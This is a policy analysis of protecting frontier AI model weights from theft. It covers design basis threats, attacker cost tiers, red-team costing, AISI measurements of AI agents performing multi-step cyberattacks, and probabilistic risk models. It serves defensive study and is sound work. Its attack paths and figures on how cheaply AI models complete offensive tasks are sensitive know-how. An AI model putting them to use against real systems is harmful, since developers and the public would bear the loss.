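- Will AI chips with the required security features be available in time? Manufacturers have to design the features in before they finalize a chip.
- Can developers certify their own secure rooms, or does that give much less assurance than government accreditation?
- Is commercially available encryption enough, or do developers need devices that only the government and its contractors can get?
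- How should a company vet foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices, and will privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring?
- How much shielding do the servers need? The draft requires racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, but Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that all of it is necessary.

The questions about encryption and shielding depend on what the attacker can do. An intelligence agency may know how well foreign services can pick up a server's emissions, while the task force has to guess or require the maximum. An official description of the attacker could therefore save developers money as well as make them safer.

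### Whether the nuclear method carries over

The case for giving AI developers an official attacker depends on five assumptions that hold reasonably well for nuclear plants:

1. The state knows the attackers and can share what it knows.
2. Their capabilities change slowly enough to write down.
3. The state can draw a line between its own duty and the company's.
4. Testers can check whether the defenses work.
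5. The asset stays in place.

Governments know about many attacks that never become public, but they depend partly on companies' reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government. A company is poorly placed to make that judgment, and if it is wrong, the government loses evidence about the attackers it is supposed to describe. A government is also unlikely to include itself among those attackers.

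A reporting duty would partly fix this. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, because a design basis threat lists capabilities without revealing how the state learned of them, and the NRC already gives operators details it withholds from the public.

A design basis threat is harder to write when attackers' capabilities change quickly. Rifles and explosives change little in a decade, whereas AI gave many novices offensive hacking skills within about two years of RAND's 2024 scores. The NRC strengthened its design basis threat in 2003 but did not put the revision into its regulations until 2007. A description of hackers that took four years to put into regulations would be badly out of date.

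The government could describe the attacker's resources and results instead of its techniques, and review the description every 12 to 18 months, as the IAEA suggests. This works best for the top tier, because a developer that plans for OC5 already assumes techniques it has never seen. It works less well for OC3, where three people with a good AI model may now do what RAND expected of ten professionals. Even for OC5, the government would review the description two or three times during a three-year building project, so the first description would have to anticipate a stronger attacker than today's.

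The division between public and private duties may be the hardest part of the design basis threat to apply to AI developers. Nuclear plants don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States." If AI developers had the same exemption, they could ignore foreign states, the attackers that most worry AI security experts. Nor could the government take over the defense above a certain level of threat, as an army might in an armed assault, because it can't stop a theft that nobody has noticed.

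Dividing the security work between developers and the state would be better than dividing the attackers between them. The developer would build the isolated network and limit access to it, while the state would supply clearances, intelligence, stronger encryption and expert testers. The state alone would still be responsible for defending against a few attacks, such as a military raid. This division fits the SL5 draft, which identifies several places where private measures may not be enough. But developers would depend on agencies that might be slow or short of staff, so the law would have to specify what a developer must do while it waits.

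Testers can carry out a real intrusion at an AI developer and try to steal a dummy file, whereas mock attackers in an exercise at a nuclear plant can't fire real bullets. But no one will spend $1 billion, the top tier's budget, on a test. Even a $10 million test, the most an OC4 operation can spend, would have only 1% of that budget, and the testers might lack the zero-days that a state keeps for important targets.

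Testers can make up for some of this by starting partway through the attack. Company A could give them an engineer's account, control of the supplier's software and a description of the network, then see whether the remaining defenses hold. The testers then don't need to find a zero-day for the first step, but the test can't show how likely a state is to get that far.

Finally, nuclear material is kept in a known building, and an inventory can reveal that some is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original behind, and the developer can't get the copy back. Developers also tend to keep copies in several data centers to serve customers. The SL5 draft confines each enclave to one building and caps outbound data to make weights more like nuclear material, but neither measure keeps research knowledge from leaving.

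A design basis threat therefore seems workable for a developer that keeps its most capable model on an isolated internal network. For models sold over the internet, a shared description of the attacker would still help developers and auditors agree on what they are trying to stop, but it wouldn't make defending against that attacker feasible.

### Lessons from other regulated industries

A design basis threat also needs a regulator that can make companies defend against it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND study, compares US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. It counts seven regimes, although one of its tables lists eight. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

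They conclude that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When any of these is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps. They find no single best design.

The clearest evidence from other sectors concerns verification. The US Department of Defense once let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked basics such as multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment at first, and found widespread noncompliance when they began auditing. An AI developer that certified its own defenses against a design basis threat would probably overrate them too.

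The rules for chemical plants show that security requirements need upkeep. They resembled a design basis threat because they set 18 security objectives and let each plant choose its measures. But an independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the program's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The legal authority for the rules then expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

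For AI, Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes, along with a fourth option of voluntary cooperation:

| Regime | Who must comply | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | Fines and suspension |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that serve federal agencies | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of authorization |
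| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors | Loss of certification |

They expect the first to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. It would place developers in the top tier if they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and might face testers from the National Security Agency (NSA). One example requirement is to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from stealing or tampering with weights. An inspector and a developer could easily disagree about how sophisticated those actors are, which a design basis threat would specify.

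The proposed levels are also lower than this wording suggests. The government-enforced standards would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4, so a developer could comply and still be vulnerable to an OC5 operation. The federal-use scheme would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. The strictest requirement would apply only to developers that volunteered for the most sensitive government work, although an attacker might want a commercial model just as much.

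The study can't settle which approach works best. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI labs.

### Proposals for a government role

No government appears to have published a design basis threat for AI developers as of early December 2026. The Trump administration has a framework for frontier models, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the framework had not been made public. So outsiders can't check whether it describes any attackers.

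More work is under way on controls. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that NIST is developing overlays as security baselines for AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't define weights or training snapshots as critical data, a gap the overlays could fill. Developers either treat their data centers like ordinary ones or improvise their own controls. Even with a better list of controls, each developer would still have to decide which attacker it must stop.

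Several proposals would give the government a larger role. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the country could protect AI systems from the most capable states if that became strategically important. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the White House work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST's AI center to speed up standards for high-security data centers. It also recommends that the NSA offer frontier developers voluntary help detecting and analyzing threats. These agencies would be the obvious choice to write an official description of the attacker, since together they have the intelligence and the experience with standards.

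*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a different idea from nuclear regulation. It proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards, much as the Department of Energy categorizes nuclear hazards. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. A hazard level measures how much harm a model could do, but it doesn't show who would try to steal the model or with what resources. A regulator could use the hazard level to decide which models need protection from OC5 and a design basis threat to define what OC5 can do.

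In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. If the government accepted that responsibility, it would have to decide which attackers developers must be able to stop and what help it owes the developers. This proposal is therefore the closest to the dispute over public and private duties.

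## The attacker's cost as a security requirement

A developer that knows which attacker it has to stop must still judge whether its defenses are strong enough. One measure is the *work factor*, which is the money, time, skill and access an attacker needs to succeed. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers this way, by estimating what an adversary would need to break them with the best available tools.

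The work factor is separate from the asset's value and from the company's spending on security. Suppose a criminal group could sell Company A's weights for $3 million and the company spends $20 million a year on security (both figures are invented). The cheapest path in the company's attack tree, through the supplier, costs $800,000, so the group would make a profit. Doubling the number of guards would raise the company's spending but leave the work factor at $800,000, because an attack through the supplier's software doesn't require getting past guards.

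Comparing the work factor with the asset's value makes sense for thieves who want money. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from such a thief. A footnote adds the condition that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That condition might not hold for a thief who exploits a flaw in a supplier's software, since the same attack could work against every company that uses it. The comparison also doesn't apply to a state that wants the weights for its own use and doesn't care what they would sell for.

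Attackers can often substitute one resource for another. USENIX's *Cost of Attack* describes an outside auditor who found a client's modem numbers, got into the network through remote-control software, and was working on the server passwords when alarms went off. Knowing more about the passwords would have saved the auditor time. A single dollar figure doesn't show such trade-offs, so an estimate should record the hours, skills and access behind it.

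### Measuring effort with real attackers

Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed the work factor as a general measure of security in *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance*, a paper from a September 2000 workshop in Ireland (dblp, *NSPW 2000*). They hypothesized that the work factor can be quantified and gives insight into the "relative strengths and weaknesses" of complex systems (quoted by Bellevue University).

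Testers' hours are more useful for comparing the relative difficulty of attacking two systems than for predicting how long a real attacker would take. If the same testers need 30 hours to break into Company A's current servers and 90 hours to break into a redesigned version (invented figures), the redesign has probably made the attack harder. Another team might need 10 hours for the current servers and 30 for the redesign, so neither team's hours are a reliable estimate of what a criminal group would need.

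Bellevue University compares a security requirement based on the attacker's cost with the ratings that tell buyers how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. Testers can set this rating by attacking several identical safes, but Company A has only one data center, and its software changes every week.

Researchers in Sweden and Britain tried to measure attackers' effort directly. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which students attacked a working university network of 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. All of the students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The researchers planted no flaws, and the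 usual administrator mostly acted only when something stopped working.

They measured effort rather than elapsed time because elapsed time means little if nobody is attacking. Their definition of effort includes the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as time, money and other resources. They did not settle how to combine these into one number, and chose students of similar ability partly to avoid the problem.

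Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. They have little success in the learning phase, breaches become much more likely in the standard phase, and success becomes rare again in the innovative phase. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which engineers use to model failures that occur at a constant average rate.

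If an attacker's cost follows the same distribution, with an average of *μ*, the chance of success within a budget of *B* is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*B*/*μ*)

Company A requires every path to cost more than OC3's $1 million. With a cap on outbound data, the cheapest path costs $2 million. If that is only the average, an attacker with $1 million still has a 39% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need an average cost of about $19.5 million.

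Students with accounts on a 1990s university network are a weak basis for predicting a theft of model weights, and the price of a bribe may not vary in this way. But whatever the exact distribution, some attackers get lucky, so a cost requirement should specify an acceptable chance of success at a given budget.

### Using rewards to set a price

Schechter defines a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Rewards can set bounds on this cost. If a company pays $50,000 for a working exploit, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break was at most $50,000.

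To set a lower bound on the cost to break, the company offers the reward for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less than the reward would have an incentive to look for it, so Schechter concludes that the cost to break is now at least the reward. A company that doesn't know what to offer can start low and raise the reward over time.

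The lower bound is the weaker of the two. Reports may also stop because skilled people are busy, don't trust the company to pay or can make more elsewhere. An intelligence agency that already has an exploit won't give it up for $50,000. Schechter was writing about packaged software, which anyone can buy and test at home, whereas few outsiders can practice on a copy of Company A's servers. The company also can't offer the public a reward for bribing its engineers.

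Company A could still use rewards for one part of its tree by persuading the supplier to offer $250,000 for any flaw that would expose a customer's files. A valid report would show that this step costs an attacker at most $250,000, and the supplier could fix the flaw.

### Points for attack potential

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rate attacks in points instead of dollars. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) scores an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity (mainly how long the attacker needs access) and equipment. The total is the *attack potential* that the attack requires.

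Suppose a thief looks for an unknown flaw in the supplier's software and uses it to read Company A's weights. The table scores this attack for a human expert and for a less skilled person using a capable AI model. The point values come from the standard, but the details of the attack are invented.

| Factor | Human expert | Less skilled person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
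| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Documents shared under a nondisclosure agreement: 3 | The same: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Several days of access: 4 | The same: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

A total of 20 to 24 is "High," 14 to 19 is "Moderate," and 10 to 13 is "Enhanced-Basic." The standard bases its requirements on these bands. A product that claims the highest of five assurance levels fails if evaluators find a successful attack that scores below 25. The supplier's software could still meet the fourth level with the expert's 20 points, but only the second with 11, even though the software is the same.

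This format is useful for a requirement because it gives evaluators a threshold and makes them show how they reached their total. But evaluators have a lot of discretion. The Common Criteria warn that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Even the score in the standard's own example, about guessing a short numeric code, is hard to reproduce. The example gives a score of 1 to an attack that takes days and needs "easy" access, while the table gives 1 point for the time and another for the access.

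A bigger problem for AI developers is that the scale stops distinguishing between attackers too early. An attack that takes four months, requires experts in several fields and needs several days of access scores 13 + 8 + 4 = 25, which is "Beyond High." OC3, with ten professionals and several months, could carry out such an attack. A crime syndicate could therefore still compromise supplier software certified at the highest level, and the bands can't separate OC3 from OC5. The standard also gives several "proficient" attackers the same 3 points as one, whereas RAND's tiers depend heavily on the number of people.

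GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compares this table with the one for smartcards, which scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately. The distinction matters when one thief finds a flaw and others reuse it with little effort. GlobalPlatform also notes in its slides that the scoring doesn't really consider multi-part attacks. Under the Common Criteria, several weaknesses can together justify a lower rating, but the points provide no way to calculate that rating. Company A would do better to use the points for individual products, such as the supplier's software, than for a complete theft.

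### RAND's budgets as thresholds

RAND's tiers include dollar budgets, so a regulator could write a requirement such as "stopping OC4 means that every path costs more than $10 million." A simple way to check the budgets before relying on them is to divide each one by the labor it is supposed to cover. RAND gives OC4 a year but describes the other durations only as "several weeks," "several months" and "years," so this table uses assumed values for those.

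| Tier | Budget | People and time | Budget per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | $10,000 | 1 person, one month | $120,000 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 10 people, four months | $300,000 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 100 people, one year | $100,000 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 1,000 people, three years | $333,000 |

OC4's $100,000 per person-year might cover salaries in many countries, but it leaves little for offices, equipment or zero-days. The budget is plausible if a state agency already has those and doesn't charge them to the operation. A company that had to hire the same hundred specialists at OC3's rate would pay $30 million.

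An attack could cost more than $10 million at market prices and still be within OC4's reach. To claim that it stops OC4, Company A should show that 100 people couldn't succeed in a year, and apply the budget only to things those people would have to buy, such as bribes.

OC5's budget is a hundred times OC4's, just as OC3's is a hundred times OC2's. A $50 million operation would cost five times OC4's budget but only 5% of OC5's. A developer that raised its work factor from $20 million to $200 million would get no credit for the increase, even though it could deter a state that valued the weights at $100 million. A regulator that relied on cost thresholds would need at least one more between OC4 and OC5.

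### What a costed test proves

A red team is a group hired to attack its client. If it records its hours and purchases, a successful test gives an upper bound on the work factor. A team that copies Company A's dummy file for $60,000 (an invented figure) has shown that the theft costs at most $60,000 for someone with the same skills and starting position. If the company gave the team an engineer's login, the upper bound must also include what a thief would pay to get one.

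A failed test shows much less. Under the exponential model, a team that spends *C* without success rules out, at 95% confidence, only average costs below about *C*/3. A failed $500,000 test rules out an average below $167,000. Company A would need about $58 million of unsuccessful testing to support the $19.5 million average that would limit OC3 to a 5% chance. In practice, it would need to combine smaller tests of individual steps with an argument about how they fit together.

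Even that much testing would leave out blackmail, and no client will pay a red team to stay hidden in a network for years. The testers also have permission to be there, so they don't have to spend money on hiding from the police.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested the security of its own research platform and published the costs. One model used less than £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack needed five independent steps but no action from the victim. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, which is probably a better estimate of an attacker's cost, since an attacker wouldn't know in advance which attempt would work.

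Neither figure includes labor. AISI found that reviewing source code with AI was easy to set up but ended up taking more staff time than any other method, because only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important reports. If that took two engineers a week, their pay would far exceed the cost of the tokens. An attacker, however, needs only one report that works and may be able to test the reports by trying them.

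Banks have more experience with realistic tests. The Bank of England runs a scheme called CBEST, and the European Central Bank and national central banks in the EU developed a similar one, TIBER-EU. Both base the scope of a test on the services whose disruption would do the most harm, such as payments. A threat intelligence firm then works out who might attack the bank and how, and a red team uses the findings to attack the bank's live systems. Only a few employees know about the test. Under TIBER-EU, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and if the red team gets stuck, the bank can give it a "leg-up," such as a login, so the team can test the next stage.

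An AI developer could use the same procedure, with its weights in place of the payment system. The schemes concentrate on plausible attackers and on what the bank can learn, and they don't produce a work factor. To get one, Company A would have to record the test's costs, including a price for every leg-up. If the test cost $200,000 and the team had to be given three logins that would each cost a thief $100,000 to obtain, the test would represent a $500,000 attack.

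### What AI-run attacks cost in 2026

AISI has also measured how far AI agents get on "The Last Ones," a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives prices for runs of 100 million tokens:

- about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6
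- an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it
- $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight

None of these models finished the attack. Other models did, but AISI had published no price for a completed run by early October, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026). One widely repeated estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, $12,500 a run, came from the writer Drew Breunig, who priced every token at the output rate. Agents mostly read text, and input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. Crosley instead multiplies the price of an Opus run by five, the ratio of the two models' list prices, and gets a few hundred dollars.

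The difference in cost per run affects whether AI is cheaper than a person. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated in April that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. At that time, Mythos Preview had finished 3 of 10 attempts. At $12,500 a run, each success would cost about $42,000, compared with $3,000 for an expert at an invented rate of $150 an hour. At that price, Bowley would be right about cost. At $425 a run, five times the Opus price, each success would cost about $1,400, less than the expert. A newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, which would halve the cost per success to about $700.

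The lower estimate seems much closer to the truth, because it starts from runs that AISI priced. Developers also can no longer cut off attackers' access to every model capable of the attack. In July, NIST and AISI reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished it once in ten attempts.

Smaller tasks cost even less. Crosley reports that GPT-5.5 solved, for $1.73, a reverse-engineering problem that had taken an expert about 12 hours. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used a version of GLM-5.3 to turn a published fix for the Chrome browser into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, which was worth $20.40 at the model developer's prices.

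These prices are for attacking a simulated network that has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack begins after the intruder has got in. They therefore don't measure the cost of stealing from a well-defended company. Company A's estimate of $600,000 for reaching the weights from inside its network may be mostly the cost of staying unnoticed, which the simulation leaves out.

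But a test with a low budget can be misleadingly reassuring. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing power let agents complete about the same number of extra steps, with no plateau. In work with the security firm Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in such tests, and solved some tasks for the first time. If Company A's AI red team fails after spending $100, the company should try $5,000 before drawing any conclusion.

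Breunig argues that defenders now have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers do. That would tie the defender's spending to the work factor more closely than buying guards does. The two sides get different returns, though, because Company A can read its own code and fix a flaw permanently but has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

### How often to renew the requirement

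AISI's prices give a rough idea of how quickly a cost estimate goes out of date. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulated network as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, for $46 instead of $85. At that rate, the cost halves about every eight months. On shorter tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. At that rate, the cost halves about every three months. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, which implies a much faster fall, but only on tasks easy enough for both to solve every time.

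AI models are also becoming more capable. Crosley cites AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two models released in the spring then exceeded that trend. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI considers relatively low.

If costs halve every three months, a requirement set at twice the attacker's budget loses its whole margin in three months, and one set at four times the budget loses it in six. Company A should therefore re-estimate the costs of the hacking steps in its attack tree every quarter, or every six months if it keeps a fourfold margin. It should also re-estimate them whenever a much stronger model comes out. A yearly review is probably enough for bribery and physical break-ins, because there is no similar reason to expect their costs to fall that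 fast.

The company can also rely more on steps that AI doesn't make cheaper. If AI cut the cost of reaching the weights from $600,000 to $60,000 (an invented figure), the remote break-in would cost $460,000, well within OC3's budget. With the outbound cap, which raises the cost of getting the weights out to $2 million, it would still cost $2.16 million. A better model can help an attacker reach the file faster, but it can't speed up the copying unless it also helps them compress the weights or get around the cap.

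## Estimating the probability of compromise

The work factor measures the resources an attacker would need for a theft. Company A also needs to know how likely a theft is, which depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed. Expressing that likelihood as a probability lets the company judge whether another control is worth its price and lets a regulator set a maximum.

### FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, breaks risk into quantities that an analyst can estimate. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss."

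The frequency of loss is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts is the number of times per year an attacker gets into a position to act, multiplied by the chance that the attacker then acts. The chance that the attacker acts depends on how much they expect to gain and how hard and risky the attack seems.

The size of a loss also has two parts. The *primary loss*, such as the cost of an investigation, comes directly from the event. The *secondary loss*, such as fines or departing customers, comes from other people's reactions and follows only some events.

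Company A might estimate (all figures are invented):

- Twenty groups a year are in a position to attack and 10% of them do, which makes 2 attempts a year.
- Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the company expects 0.1 thefts a year, or one every ten years.
- A theft costs $50 million directly and has an 80% chance of costing another $500 million through reactions, for an average of $450 million.

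The expected loss is $45 million a year. A control that halved the chance of success would save $22.5 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $10 million a year.

The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes a version of the method called Open FAIR. Two of its rules suit weight theft badly. It counts only losses to the asset's owner, so if a stolen model helped someone build a weapon, the harm to the victims would enter the calculation only through lawsuits and fines. It also counts a loss only once the owner observes it, so a state's secret copying of Company A's weights would count as no loss. Company A should count every successful copy, noticed or not, and a regulator should add the harm to the public.

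### Simulation over ranges

Company A's figure of 2 attempts a year is uncertain. The Open Group tells analysts to give a range that they are 90% confident contains the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. A *Monte Carlo simulation* then picks a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs.

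Suppose Company A's ranges are 0.5 to 8 attempts a year and a 1% to 25% chance of success per attempt. If both inputs follow log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail, the median is still 0.1 thefts a year, but the 90% range runs from one theft every 84 years to one every 14 months. The chance of at least one theft in a year, averaged over both distributions, is about 16%. Using only the single best guesses gave about 10%, because that calculation excluded the unlikely cases in which theft is very frequent.

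The company can also see which research would help. Even if it learned the exact number of attempts, the range would still run from 0.02 to 0.5 thefts a year, so it needs better evidence about its defenses too.

### Bayesian attack graphs

FAIR lets an analyst enter the chance of success as a single estimate. With a *Bayesian attack graph*, the analyst calculates it from the structure of the network. Like an ordinary attack graph, it shows which footholds lead to which others, but it also gives each step a probability. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) uses two rules to combine these probabilities. If an intruder needs several footholds at once, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that every step fails and subtracts it from 1.

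At Company A, an intruder might have a 10% chance of controlling an engineer's laptop and, independently, a 5% chance of controlling the supplier's software. From the laptop, the intruder has a 20% chance of reaching the weights, and from the supplier's software a 60% chance (all figures are invented). The overall chance of reaching the weights is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 4.9%

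The calculation also works backward. If the company discovers an intruder on the weight servers, the chance that the intruder controls the supplier's software rises from 5% to 62%, and the chance that the intruder controls the laptop rises from 10% to 45%. Investigators should therefore check the supplier's software first, although the laptop was the more likely foothold before the discovery.

Large graphs require efficient algorithms. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that storing every combination of node states for a 40-node graph would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. Their method handles hundreds of nodes.

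The inputs are a bigger problem. Researchers often take them from CVSS, a standard score for software flaws. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that CVSS estimates a flaw's impact rather than the chance that someone exploits it, and they prefer the part of the score that covers how hard a flaw is to exploit. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) describes how to measure the effect of uncertain inputs. In Company A's case, if the 60% could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the overall chance would be between 3.5% and 6.4%.

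The 2015 model also leaves out zero-days, social engineering and insiders, such as a bribed engineer, and it treats all attackers as equally skilled. It assumes an attack is already under way, so the 4.9% is a probability per attack, and Company A still has to multiply it by the number of attacks.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of loss.

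A developer can also start from the yearly risk it will accept and calculate the highest chance of success it can allow per attempt. If Company A expects 100 attempts a year and wants to keep its yearly risk at 10%, each attempt can have at most about a 0.1% chance of success. If cheaper AI agents increased the number of attempts to 1,000, the company would have to reduce that chance to about 0.01% to keep the same yearly risk.

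Real attempts are rarely independent, because they often depend on the same weakness, as the ten supplier routes all depended on one outbound cap. If attackers can get in only through a particular flaw in the supplier's software, and there is a 5% chance that the flaw exists, ten attempts together still have only a 5% chance of success. The shared flaw is much worse for a regulator, because if ten developers use the same supplier, there is a 5% chance that all ten lose their weights. That would almost never happen if their risks were independent.

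Assuming that security controls fail independently makes a company look safer than it is. If two controls each fail 10% of the time, and half of each one's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, both will fail about 5% of the time, not the 1% expected if they were independent.

FAIR's more detailed version suggests another reason for caution. It ranks attackers by percentile of capability and assumes that a control at the 90th percentile stops every attempt by attackers below that level and no attempt by those above it. A thousand attempts by amateurs would then add nothing to the risk, while one attempt by a capable state would be enough to defeat the control. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since weak attackers sometimes get lucky. Company A should at least estimate the number of attempts separately for each tier of attacker.

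### What a clean record proves

A developer whose weights have never been stolen can't conclude from that alone that its yearly risk is low. Suppose four developers each go five years without a theft, which makes 20 developer-years. If the true rate were *r* thefts per developer per year, the chance of no thefts in that time would be e^(−20*r*). This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.15, so at 95% confidence the record can't rule out a rate as high as 0.15 thefts per developer per year.

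That is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, but the record is weak evidence of how much lower. The chance of 20 clean developer-years is 82% if the rate is 1% and 37% if the rate is 5%, so the record favors the lower rate by only about two to one. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 clean developer-years.

Unnoticed thefts weaken the evidence further. If developers notice only half of all thefts, a record that limits the rate of noticed thefts to 15% limits the total rate only to 30%. The real record also includes at least one leak.

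Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that cryptographers have much better evidence for the security of their systems than AI developers have for theirs. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nevo says there is no similarly reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights.

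### The AI 2027 forecast

Because the record is thin, some people have tried to forecast theft by judgment. The most detailed attempt is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. It adapts RAND's five levels. A developer meets a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching tier from stealing them in under two months. It meets a level on a separate scale for research secrets if it has a 95% chance of keeping an attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes from the past month.

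Dean combined judgments about companies' incentives with anonymous polls at two security workshops, one with 30 participants and one with 10. These are the estimates for the leading US developer:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
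| Of those, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the scenario, China steals the developer's best model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month and helps tighten security.

The estimate of the share of staff who leak starts at 0.5%, which Dean calls roughly consistent with the share of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. The smaller poll gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person. If the researchers' risks are independent, that implies a risk of about 0.36% each, somewhat below Dean's figure.

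In the larger poll, 21 of 27 respondents (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. The 78% is the share of respondents who thought theft more likely than not, rather than an estimate of the probability of theft.

Dean also adjusted some poll results to fit the scenario. The smaller group gave a 46.9% chance that the government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month, and a 41.5% chance that a data center on the scale of Stargate, a planned AI complex, would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both estimates because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement, then included both events in the scenario. The theft in early 2027 is therefore part of a story Dean considers plausible, and the forecast includes no probability for it.

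### How the forecast compares with events

Dean's estimates of security levels have matched later evidence well so far. Experts at a January 2026 workshop (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) said many labs' security was still close to that of a startup or a university, which fits level 2. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, close to Dean's estimate for that month, although RAND's SL3, unlike Dean's, has no two-month limit.

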